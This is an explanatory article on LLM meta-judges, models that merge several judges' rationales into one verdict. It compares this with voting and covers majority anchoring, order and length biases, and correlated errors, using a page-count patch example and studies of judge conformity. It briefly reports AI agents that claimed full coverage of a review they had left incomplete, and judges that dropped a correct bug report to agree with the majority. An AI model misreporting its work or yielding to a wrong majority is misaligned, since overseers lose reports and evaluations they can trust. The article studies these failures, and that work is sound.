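# How language models go wrong when they combine many evaluation rationales in one prompt

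## What a meta-judge is and what it reads

A meta-judge is a language model that reads several written evaluations of the same piece of work and gives one final verdict on it. The evaluations usually come from other language models, called judges. Developers routinely ask a judge whether an answer is correct, what score it deserves, or which of two answers is better, because human evaluation is slow and expensive. A judge's verdict is its conclusion, and its rationale is the written reasoning it gives for that conclusion. A rationale that lists faults is a critique.

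The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) calls the meta-judge a "judge of judges". It also applies the term to a model that grades one judgment or picks the better of two. Reading many rationales at once is harder and has failures that those tasks don't.

Scientific conferences have long used a human version of this procedure. A paper at a large machine learning conference typically receives three or four reviews, and an area chair then writes a metareview recommending a decision. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) compared metareviews of papers with equivalent reviewer scores. Metareviews written with a language model's help recommended acceptance more often than human ones, while those written entirely by a model tended to be harsher. So who writes the metareview can affect the recommendation, even when the reviewers'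 scores are equivalent.

### Why one verdict is not enough

A judge can give different verdicts on the same input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) sent identical inputs to four judges ten times each, with temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's output) at zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed from run to run, depending on the judge. The changes were concentrated on close calls. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, the rate rose to about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once.

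Older and smaller judges do worse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the trials differed from the judge's most common verdict, and a majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-trial result. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so these figures describe a stress test.

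Running the same judge repeatedly sometimes adds very little information. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents that had left a review incomplete admitted the gap, omitted it or claimed full coverage. It judged each of 774 runs eight times and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them.

Repetition cannot correct a mistake that a judge makes every time, which is why several different judges are used. Ayyagari also tested fifteen pairwise model rankings that were expected to hold, for example because a vendor sells one model as the better of the two. Twelve held in every re-run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held with every judge that evaluated them, so a second judge overturned a third of the rankings that the first one reproduced. Different judges can still share errors, so each added judge does not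 provide the same amount of new information.

### From the case to the final verdict

Once there are several judgments, something has to combine them. With a meta-judge the procedure runs as follows.

1. The designer fixes the case: the task, the answer or answers under evaluation, and any material the judges may consult, such as test results.
2. Each judge receives the case and writes a verdict and a rationale without seeing what the others wrote. (In a debate, by contrast, models respond to one another over several rounds.)
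3. A program collects the judgments into a pool. At this point it may shuffle them, shorten them or remove the judges' names.
4. The program places the pool in a single prompt, usually together with the case, and adds instructions on how to weigh it.
5. The meta-judge reads the prompt and gives the final verdict.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, studied this arrangement with pools of two to four judges, each of which had scored two competing answers. They shuffled the judgments so that their order would not distort the results, and they tested the meta-judge in two modes. In select mode, it picked the best judgment, whose verdict became final. In conclude mode, it read the judgments and wrote its own.

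In select mode, the meta-judge must pick a judgment from the pool, so if every judge is wrong, its verdict is wrong too. In conclude mode, it can reject a unanimous verdict or combine faults noted in different rationales. Ma and colleagues had to reword their first select-mode prompt because the meta-judge picked the better of the two *answers* instead of the best *judgment*. A model can easily make this mistake when the prompt contains both the case and the pool.

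Voting is an alternative to a meta-judge that takes less computation. It picks the most common verdict in the pool and ignores the rationales. Suppose *n* judges evaluate a case *x* and produce the rationales and verdicts (*r*₁, *v*₁), …, (*r*ₙ, *v*ₙ). Voting depends only on how often each value occurs among the *v*'s. A meta-judge's output depends on *x*, every *r* and every *v*, and also on their order, because a prompt is a sequence. Each extra input is a possible source of both information and error. An override is a final verdict from the meta-judge that differs from the result of voting.

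### Seven rationales about one patch

Suppose a website shows search results in pages, and a function calculates how many pages are needed. The original function divides the number of results by the number per page and throws away the remainder. With 10 results and 3 per page it returns 3, and the last result never appears. A programmer submits a patch that adds 1 to the quotient. Seven judges then assess the patch.

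Five call it correct, and their rationales work through the case of 10 results, where the patched function returns 4, as it should. Two call it incorrect. One gives only a general complaint that adding 1 looks careless and will probably cause trouble. The other gives a specific input, 9 results with 3 per page, for which the patched function returns 4 although 3 pages are enough.

Voting gives the wrong verdict, "correct", by five to two. It discards the 9-result input, the most useful thing in the pool, and gives the rationale that contains it the same weight as the vague complaint. A good reader could recover the right verdict with one line of arithmetic, 9 / 3 + 1 = 4, without having to trust the judge who found the input. The five approvals then no longer matter, since a patch can work on 10 results and still fail on 9.

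A vote also cannot reveal when a correct verdict has a bad reason behind it, as the vague complaint illustrates. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by comparing judges' rationales with reference rationales for the same cases. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between answers, 59.0% of the correct verdicts from RRM-32B, a model built for judging, came with reasoning that did not match the reference. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro was 5.6%, but the comparison favors that model because it also produced the references and decided what matched them.

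Careful reading is also not enough to tell whether a rationale is correct. In a human evaluation for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, annotators read rationales and inferred which verdict each one supported. When the judge had been wrong, they inferred its wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct verdict from only 2%. A mistaken rationale is therefore usually coherent and clearly supports the mistaken verdict. If the dissenting judge had claimed that the patch returns 5 pages for 9 results, the claim would have looked just as specific, and only the code could show that it was false. A meta-judge that receives the pool without the case cannot check this.

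There are four main ways in which the last call can go wrong:

- Majority anchoring moves the final verdict towards the most common verdict by more than its evidence warrants, so that five approvals outweigh a working counterexample.
- An order effect occurs when rearranging the same seven rationales is enough to change the final verdict.
- A preference for long or confident rationales gives weight to their style at the expense of what they establish.
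- Capture occurs when the final verdict follows one wrong rationale, such as one with an invented failing input, against better evidence in the pool or in the case itself.

### Scoring, filtering and adjudicating

Some systems keep the judgments separate for as long as possible. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) proposed a three-stage pipeline. First, people draft a rubric and GPT-4 expands it into seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Accuracy and logical soundness have the most weight, at 0.2 each, and the others (completeness, relevance, fairness, clarity and impact) have 0.15 or 0.1. Second, several models score each judgment against the rubric. Third, the pipeline discards judgments that score below 4.5. The paper's abstract describes three scoring models, but its best results come from two, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

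Li and colleagues tested the pipeline on 350 GPT-4o-mini judgments of answer pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers. Of the raw judgments, 61.71% were correct. Of those that passed the filter, 77.26% were correct when the two models scored independently and "more than half" of the scores, meaning both, had to exceed the threshold. The second figure measures precision, so it covers only the judgments the filter kept, and the cases it discarded are left without a verdict.

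Precision fell to 72.58% in a panel discussion, where a model receives the other's assessment while making its own. Adding an agent to summarise the discussion lowered it further, to 65.38%. That agent's input included the question, both answers, the judgment and all the assessments of that judgment, so it is the part of the system closest to a meta-judge with a pool. Li and colleagues suggest information overload as the cause, but that is a guess, and one comparison on 350 judgments cannot settle it.

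In late 2026, researchers are using a full pool for cases where judges disagree. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines why coding agents submit wrong programs after checking their own work. The programs did finite element analysis, in which engineers divide a structure into small pieces to calculate how it deforms. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 independently classified 249 failed submissions using six categories of checking failure, and could apply more than one category to each submission. All three models gave identical labels in 104 cases, and those labels became final. The other 145 went to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra.

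This adjudicator works in conclude mode. It receives the original case, including the reference program and test results, along with each judge's labels, rationales and uncertainty flag. Anonymous identifiers replace the judges' names. The adjudicator can keep labels, remove them, or add ones that no judge proposed, but its instructions forbid it to take a majority vote or defer to any judge. It is called only when the judges visibly disagree, so an error that all three share never reaches it. Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that both the judges and the adjudicator may still have misclassified cases.

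To build some of their reference rationales, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro merge three human judgments, and gave it the opposite instructions. If a majority preferred one answer for specific reasons, its verdict had to agree with the majority. It also had to accept the reviewers' factual findings instead of evaluating the answers afresh. On the page-count patch, a meta-judge following these instructions would have to write a well-argued defence of the wrong verdict. The instructions make more sense when the reviewers are people and the goal is to summarise their preferences.

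A model can also adjudicate without reading a pool of rationales. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 graded 40 proofs on which a panel of judges and a human grader had disagreed, without seeing either side's grade. It sided with the human on 15 of the 25 proofs that the panel had passed and the human had failed. A blind adjudicator cannot be misled by a persuasive rationale, but it also cannot use one, so it would have to find the 9-result input by itself.

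### Direct and indirect evidence

Studies in which a model combines evaluations provide direct evidence about meta-judges. Many other experiments have a model combine candidate solutions, other models' answers, or documents. These provide only indirect evidence, even though their prompts also list several texts and ask for one output.

There are at least two reasons for caution. First, a worked solution is itself the thing being assessed, so a reader can follow its steps and find the bad one, whereas checking a rationale means going back to the case it discusses. Second, wrong answers to a numerical problem can scatter over many values, so agreement among several solutions is informative. If the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", all the judges who are wrong about a case automatically agree with one another.

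Li and colleagues write that panel discussion consistently beats other methods in question answering and multi-turn dialogue, but in their own meta-judging tests it did worse than both independent voting and weighted averaging. They attribute this to opinions converging during discussion, which does harm on very difficult cases where a correct minority opinion needs to survive. An experiment on combined solutions can therefore suggest what a meta-judge might do with a pool of rationales, but the size of an effect, and sometimes its direction, needs to be tested on evaluations.

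## Does reading the rationales beat counting the verdicts?

Suppose a meta-judge reads the seven rationales about the page-count patch and answers "incorrect". It is right and voting is wrong, but that doesn't prove that the rationales helped. The meta-judge also had the code, so it may have found the fault by itself. Or it may have reacted to the bare fact that two judges dissented. Three comparisons separate these explanations:

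- Voting on the same pool. If the meta-judge does no better than voting, the extra model call buys nothing.
- A fresh judgment, in which the same model evaluates the case without the pool. If this does just as well, the pool contributed nothing.
- Verdicts without rationales, in which the model sees the case and the list of verdicts but none of the reasoning. The gap between this and the full pool measures what the written reasoning adds.

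Comparing a meta-judge with one of its judges cannot replace any of these, because voting may already improve on a single judge.

### How often an override has to be right

When only two verdicts are possible, the comparison with voting depends on just two numbers. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the meta-judge overrides the vote, and *p* its flip precision. Overriding a wrong vote always gives the right verdict, and overriding a right vote always gives the wrong one. A share *sp* of all cases therefore goes from wrong to right, and a share *s*(1 − *p*) goes from right to wrong:

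net accuracy change = *sp* − *s*(1 − *p*) = *s* × (2*p* − 1)

In an invented example, voting is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, and the meta-judge overrides the vote on 100 of them. If 60 of its overrides are right, it gains 60 cases and loses 40, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If only 45 are right, accuracy falls to 79%. The meta-judge breaks even when half its overrides are right (a flip precision of 50%), however accurate the vote is.

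Breaking even is hard when most votes are already right. If the meta-judge overrode votes at random in this example, its flip precision would be only 20%, because 20% of the votes are wrong. To break even, it has to override wrong votes at four times the rate of right ones. If voting were 95% accurate, it would need nineteen times the rate. Overriding therefore becomes riskier as the vote becomes more accurate. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), GPT-4o read the logs of debates between models and made 70 right and 94 wrong flips in 1,754 cases. Its flip precision was 42.7%, and the net loss was 1.37 percentage points.

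With more than two possible verdicts, such as scores from 1 to 5, an override can also replace one wrong verdict with another. Those overrides don't affect accuracy, so a meta-judge can improve on the vote even with a flip precision below 50%. For example, if 40 of 100 overrides correct a wrong vote, 30 replace a right one and 30 swap one wrong verdict for another, flip precision is 40%, but the meta-judge still gets 10 more cases right than the vote.

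### When counting is enough

If judges err independently and their accuracies are known, the best way to combine their verdicts, according to decision theory, is a weighted count in which a judge with accuracy *q* has weight log(*q* / (1 − *q*)). With two equally likely verdicts, one judge who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time.

*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) argues that language models don't fit this theory because their errors depend strongly on one another and their rationales carry information that their verdicts lack. It cites two studies from 2024 in which a model that summarised the rationales beat a simple majority vote. This is the main case for reading the rationales, but the evidence is indirect because that work is about combining models' answers.

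Voting also stops helping once the remaining errors are systematic. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had judges check whether research reports and coding agents' work logs met specific requirements. Repeated votes from the same judge gave most of their improvement within three to five votes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a majority of 16 grades was slightly worse than a single grade. The 16 grades mostly agreed with one another, and their main fault was being too generous.

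A meta-judge has more to gain from a pool of different models, because when one judge errs, another will often have the right verdict. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found an average overlap of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. But low overlap also helps voting, since judges that err on different cases outvote each other's mistakes.

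### Comparisons on evaluation tasks

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) compared several voting rules with a final judge. Their judges evaluated answers to questions about contracts. A judge splits an answer into single assertions, labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point the answer left out. The jury was three versions of Claude Haiku, a small model, fine-tuned for this task. The final judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a larger model not fine-tuned for it.

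| Way of combining the judges | Agreement with human labels | Points labelled "incorrect" (humans: 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.4% | 1 |
| Majority vote, but any "incorrect" label wins | 85.2% | 3 |
| Same rule, with two judges trained on extra errors | 84.5% | 20 |
| Fixed order of priority among labels | 84.2% | 1 |
| Final judge | 80.6% | 1 |

The final judge came last, 4.8 points behind the majority vote. The same Sonnet model had scored 71.6% or 75.7% working alone, depending on how the researchers matched its labels to the human ones. So the jury's work seems to have helped the final judge, but using the final judge still gave a worse result than counting the jury's votes.

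The likely reason is that the final judge was weaker at this task than the judges it was correcting, since several of the fine-tuned Haiku models scored above 80% alone. The result is therefore weak evidence about a meta-judge that is as good as its judges. The comparison also differs from one using a full pool of rationales. The judges produced labelled assertions with little argument, and the final judge may not have read all three outputs, since Enguehard and colleagues write that it refined the output of "the fine-tuned model", in the singular.

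The last column shows that the majority vote labelled only one of the 2,144 points as incorrect, while people labelled 24 that way. Training two judges on extra errors and letting any single judge's "incorrect" label win raised the count to 20 and lowered agreement by less than one point. The paper gives only totals, so some of those 20 may not be points that people labelled incorrect. A counting rule can therefore preserve a single judge's objection without reading the rationales. It would return the right verdict on the page-count patch, but it would return the same verdict if the vague complaint were the only objection.

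*SMART* (2026) describes a system that verifies claims using premises for and against them. One version, the "aggregating judge", draws on both sides when it decides. *SMART* warns that the justifications this judge relies on can bias its decision, because a model wrote each one while considering only one premise. A "reasoning judge", which also takes in the premises on both sides, gave more consistent results across models and datasets. The premises are evidence about the claim, not evaluations of an answer, so this test falls between direct and indirect evidence. It still suggests that a meta-judge should work from the case itself where it can and treat the rationales as leads to check.

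A larger gain over voting comes from checking critiques one at a time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies how to filter out invalid mathematical proofs before experts read them, while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. The voting baseline collects many verdicts on a proof and rejects it if enough of them are "reject". In the paper's own method, OSVerify, a model first searches the whole proof and its parts for possible errors. A validator then receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error, and judges whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. It scores every proposed error this way, and the highest score becomes the proof's score.

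With gpt-oss-120b as the model for both stages, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of the invalid proofs in a set of competition problems, while voting rejected 38.4%. On research-level problems, the figures were 58.0% and 35.9%. Part of this gain may come from OSVerify's more thorough search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of reading a given set of critiques. But Nie and colleagues also found that the same model was much better at separating serious errors from harmless ones than at separating invalid proofs from valid ones. It scored 0.90 on the first task and 0.68 on the second, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

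On the patch, this procedure would confirm the 9-result input, dismiss the vague complaint and ignore the five approvals. But it can reject a valid proof if the validator wrongly confirms a single invented error. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections, the untrained gpt-oss-120b version rejected none of the invalid competition proofs, the same as voting. OSVerify never puts the critiques into one prompt, so its success is evidence for reading critiques, but not for reading them all together.

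Even specific rationales can fail to settle which grade is right. The olympiad study also tested a grader that writes a defence of each possible grade and lets an algorithm choose among them. On one proof, the grader described an off-by-one error as "clearly a transcription slip" when defending a 7 and as a critical algebraic error when defending a 5. Both defences were plausible. This grader did better than repeated voting, but its algorithm breaks ties in favour of the lower grade. Some of the improvement may come from that rule, since the main problem was generous grading.

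### Wrong candidates and the value of a fresh start

The most thorough use of the three comparisons is on candidate solutions, so it is indirect evidence. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, sets of four candidate solutions to competition mathematics problems. The 60 problems came from two 2025 contests, AIME and HMMT. Farmanfarmaian built 472 sets with a known number of correct candidates and compared five arms:

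- In aggregation, the model reads the problem and the four solutions, each cut off at its first answer, and then writes its own solution.
- In a fresh solve, the same model sees only the problem, with the same settings and the same limit on output length.
- In the answers-only arm, it sees the problem and the four final answers without any working.
- Voting takes the most common of the four answers.
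- An oracle uses the answer key to pick a correct candidate whenever there is one. It marks the ceiling for any method that can only select.

| Correct candidates | Aggregation | Fresh solve | Answers only | Voting | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 100% |

When no candidate was correct, aggregation still found the right answer 15.5% of the time, which voting could not do. But the model did considerably better when it saw no candidates at all, so aggregation's advantage over voting doesn't prove that the model pieced together a solution from flawed ones. The loss from seeing candidates was concentrated on problems the model could solve at least once in 24 attempts. The result is statistically narrow, since answering with and without candidates led to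 different outcomes on only about 20 of the 55 problems in this group.

When two or more candidates were correct, aggregation beat a fresh solve by 29 points. It scored lower than voting, which needs no further model call, but the two differed on only 14 problems, so that gap is inconclusive. The legal study found the same order, with the final judge doing better than it did unaided but worse than the vote.

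The case with only one correct candidate most resembles the lone working counterexample. In that case, aggregation scored 67.2% and voting 15.6%. Aggregation also beat solving the problem afresh by 24 points on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. The advantage over voting may not carry over to judging, since a rationale is harder to check than a worked solution.

Which method does better overall depends on how often each situation occurs. Farmanfarmaian chose the proportions, so the results cannot simply be averaged. If 80% of pools had at least two correct candidates, 10% had one and 10% had none, the figures in the table would put aggregation about one point ahead of voting. If the shares were 90%, 5% and 5%, aggregation would be about three points behind. As with overrides, when voting is already accurate, aggregation has less room to improve on it and more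 room to do worse.

When two or more candidates were correct, there is no reliable evidence that the written working added anything to the bare answers. Aggregation originally beat the answers-only arm by 17.7 points in this group, but the scoring took the first answer in each response, and the answers-only responses sometimes mentioned an intermediate value before the correct final answer. Farmanfarmaian generated the responses again and scored them both ways. The gap was 16.1 points by first answer and 0.8 by final answer. The gains and losses relative to a fresh solve remained after the change in scoring.

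#### Why the wrong candidates did harm

Relevant but mistaken reasoning may have misled the model. To test this, Farmanfarmaian replaced the wrong candidates with solutions to other problems, matched for length. Accuracy was 16.4 points lower than when the model solved the problem from scratch, so even irrelevant solutions hurt accuracy. Accuracy was 4.5 points higher with the wrong but relevant candidates than with the irrelevant ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the model's 192 wrong answers after reading irrelevant solutions, 104 matched an answer from one of those solutions.

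Another experiment moved each candidate's final answer into a separate field and left the reasoning unchanged. Substituting a different wrong answer in that field made the model 6.8 points more likely to give that answer. Masking the field lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points (uncertainty range −5.0 to +3.6), but the masking was incomplete because in almost every problem the answer also appeared earlier in the reasoning.

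The model also wrote much less when it had candidates to read. When none of the candidates was correct, it produced an average of 1,737 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 8,310 when it solved problems from scratch. The candidates may have replaced work the model would otherwise have done, but the experiments don't test this.

The model could combine partial results when they were easy to use. In a constructed task, two wrong candidates each contained one of two numbers whose sum was the right answer. Aggregation solved 76.7% of these problems, while the fresh-solve and answers-only arms solved none.

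These results come from one model, tested only on mathematics. It has 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026, and was not trained in aggregation. Farmanfarmaian also tried a version trained to reason at length, but it failed to produce a correct candidate on only three problems, too few to tell whether the harm persists. A stronger model might be better at ignoring bad candidates.

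In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) also found that a small judge model did little better than a majority vote. The judge, DeepSeek-R1-7B, scored candidate answers to 500 school mathematics problems and reached 56.8% accuracy, against 55.8% for the vote. On a separate set of 30 questions, it got three fewer right than the vote, a difference of 10 percentage points.

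### Biases that a meta-judge inherits

Ma and colleagues worked with evaluations, but they asked instead whether a meta-judge is harder to sway than a single judge. They used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, which has questions in eight categories such as writing and coding, and 439 pairs from CALM-Alignment, which draws on human preferences. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 each served as the meta-judge. Those three models and R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B supplied the judgments.

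Ma and colleagues altered the prompt in four ways, one at a time. They swapped the order of the two answers, lengthened one answer without improving it, added a statement that most people preferred one of them, or told the judge to reason through the task before looking at the answers. They then measured the consistency rate, the share of the *N* cases in which the verdict stayed the same:

consistency rate = (number of cases with *y*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ′) / *N*

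Here *y*ᵢ is the verdict on case *i* with the original prompt, and *y*ᵢ′ is the verdict with the altered one.

Meta-judges were less consistent than single judges, by 1.4 points on average. The added statement about popular opinion caused the largest drop, about 2.6 points, while swapping the answers made no clear difference. Debate reduced consistency much more, by about 8 points after the first round.

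Pools of two did worse than a single judge, while pools of three or four did about as well as a single judge. The exact effect of pool size is uncertain because the appendix prints identical statistics for both modes together and for conclude mode alone. Larger pools helped most when the answers swapped positions. In conclude mode, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on CALM-Alignment rose from 79.3% with a single judge to 85.4% with a pool of four. Overall, select and conclude mode differed by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

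A meta-judge can have a high consistency rate without being accurate. If it called every pair a tie, it would score 100%. Conversely, a judge that corrects a mistake after reasoning through the task lowers its consistency rate. The rate also counts changes that would have happened anyway, since judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt.

The design also limits what the study shows about reading a pool. Ma and colleagues planted each bias in the case itself, which every judge and the meta-judge saw. When the prompt said that most people preferred the first answer, the meta-judge could pick up that bias both from the judges and directly from the prompt. The study therefore measures how much bias a meta-judge inherits. It doesn't test whether a meta-judge prefers longer rationales or follows the majority *within the pool*, which separate conformity experiments examine. Because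 the baseline is a single judge, the study also doesn't show whether a vote by the same judges would have been more consistent.

Adding a judge without position bias to the pool did not reliably help. Ma and colleagues used PINE, which changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the two answers cannot affect the verdict. They applied it to an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, and added that model's judgments to the pool. On CALM-Alignment, with all the other judges present, consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 80.6% to 84.5% for Llama in select mode but fell from 85.9% to 80.6% for DeepSeek-V3 in conclude mode.

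In select mode, the meta-judges chose the PINE judgment less often than chance would predict. Ma and colleagues suggest that they treated it as just another opinion and perhaps favoured judgments with more compelling explanations. Another possible reason is that the underlying model was older and its judgments may have been worse. A meta-judge can't tell from a single rationale whether the judge would have reached the same verdict with the answers in the other order. It would need to see both versions.

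## Following the majority among the rationales

A meta-judge is often right to lean towards the most common verdict. The lean becomes majority anchoring only when it is stronger than the evidence behind the majority justifies.

### When the majority deserves to be followed

Suppose every judge is right with probability *q* and errs independently of the others, and that "correct" and "incorrect" are equally likely before anyone judges. If *a* judges call the work correct and *b* call it incorrect, then

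odds that the work is correct = (*q* / (1 − *q*))^(*a* − *b*)

Five of the seven judges approved the page-count patch and two rejected it, a margin of three. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the odds that the patch works depend only on this margin, and are (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 13 to 1. A reader who knew only the verdicts should therefore be 93% sure that the patch works. With seven approvals and no rejections, the figure would be 99.7%.

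These assumptions also underlie the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time.

The judges must be better than chance on the case in question, and a good average doesn't guarantee that. If two-thirds of cases are ordinary and the rest contain a trap, a judge that is right on 95% of the ordinary cases and 20% of the trap cases is right 70% of the time overall. Adding more such judges makes the majority worse on the trap cases. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves the equivalent result for repeated answers from one model. As the number of answers grows, voting becomes certain to pick the model's most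 likely answer, whether or not it is right.

Judges are not independent when they make the same mistake for the same reason. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls the result "confabulation consensus", in which many models reach one wrong answer by similar reasoning. For example, all five rationales approving the patch work through the same convenient input, 10 results, so voting counts one passed test five times. A meta-judge that reads the rationales can detect the repetition.

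### Nine judges, about two votes

The number of effective votes expresses this loss as a single figure: how many independent judges would provide as much information as the actual panel. Let *ρ* be the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if both always err on the same cases. Averaging *n* independent judges divides the variance of their error by *n*. When the errors are correlated, the variance shrinks only by a factor of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), which gives

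effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or 1.99 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tasks of 1,000 items each. Three of the tasks concern inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. The right label in these three tasks is the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the model picks the better of two answers, so this task provides the most direct evidence about judges.

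| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The formula treats all pairs of judges as equally correlated, but on MNLI the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli therefore repeated the calculation using the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which doesn't require equal correlations, and got 2.16 effective votes instead of 2.18. Smaller panels drawn from the nine judges also followed the formula closely, and five already provided 1.96 effective votes.

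The comparison with the best single judge has limited practical use, because finding that judge requires the answer key. Some of the inference items are also ambiguous, so a model can reasonably disagree with most annotators on them. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity doesn't explain the result.

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous labels were still more accurate than split ones, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

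Using models from different companies made little difference, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. A meta-judge that reads nine rationales may therefore be reading the same mistaken reasoning in different words. The low overlaps that Peng and colleagues found suggest that newer judges may make more varied errors, but overlap is a different measure from *ρ* and can't replace it in the formula.

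A correlation of 0.44 would leave the seven judges of the patch with 1.9 effective votes. A crude correction is to shrink the three-vote margin in the same proportion, to about 0.8. The odds that the patch works then fall from 13:1 to about 2:1. The majority is still some evidence that the patch works, but one failing input that the meta-judge can confirm is much stronger evidence that it doesn't.

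Weighting the judges differently doesn't recover the lost information. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges, as well as a standard statistical method for estimating each judge's error rates, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the independent prediction. There is indirect evidence that reading the work under evaluation can add information that the votes lack. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), rules that combined the vote count with a judge's ranking of candidate solutions reached about 71% accuracy and clearly beat voting, because they selected correct answers that were outnumbered. Where most candidates were right, however, voting did better than picking the top-ranked candidate.

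### How seven judges became unanimous

Kohli's judges never saw one another's work, but Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured what happens when judges do. Seven judges from seven providers, including Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-max, labelled 600 solutions to short coding problems as correct or incorrect. Shu ran each solution against a full set of tests to check whether it worked.

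In the first, blind round, each judge saw only the problem and the program. In each of three further rounds, it judged the same program again after also seeing the other six judges' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, in random order and without names. The verdict had to come on the first line of the reply, so the judge couldn't write out an analysis first.

One round of discussion removed almost all disagreement. On the 291 programs with usable replies in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, and two more rounds brought it to 99.3%. Accuracy barely changed, with the majority right on 91.8% of the programs before the discussion and 92.4% afterwards, a difference of two programs.

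The errors became much harder to spot after discussion. In the blind round, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After the last round, the majority was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. A system that sends split votes to a person or a meta-judge would have caught two-thirds of the errors before the discussion and none after it. Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of a partial set of tests. This corrected the majority verdict on two programs in the blind round but changed no verdicts after any round of discussion.

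On a slightly larger set of 323 programs, judges changed 276 verdicts after first seeing the other judges' views. Excluding six cases where the other judges were tied, 260 of 270 changes (96.3%) were towards the majority view. Random changes would mostly have gone the other way, because most judges start out in the majority. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

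#### Agreement without arguments or peers

Good arguments could have produced the same pattern, so Shu reran the second pass under three other conditions. In the first, judges saw random verdicts with stock justifications unrelated to the program. In the second, they saw the other judges' real verdicts without the reasoning. In the third, they saw nothing from other judges and were asked to look carefully again. The table covers the 280 programs with usable replies in every condition.

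| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| Only the program, first pass | 43.2% | – |
| Only the program, second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% | 69.0% |
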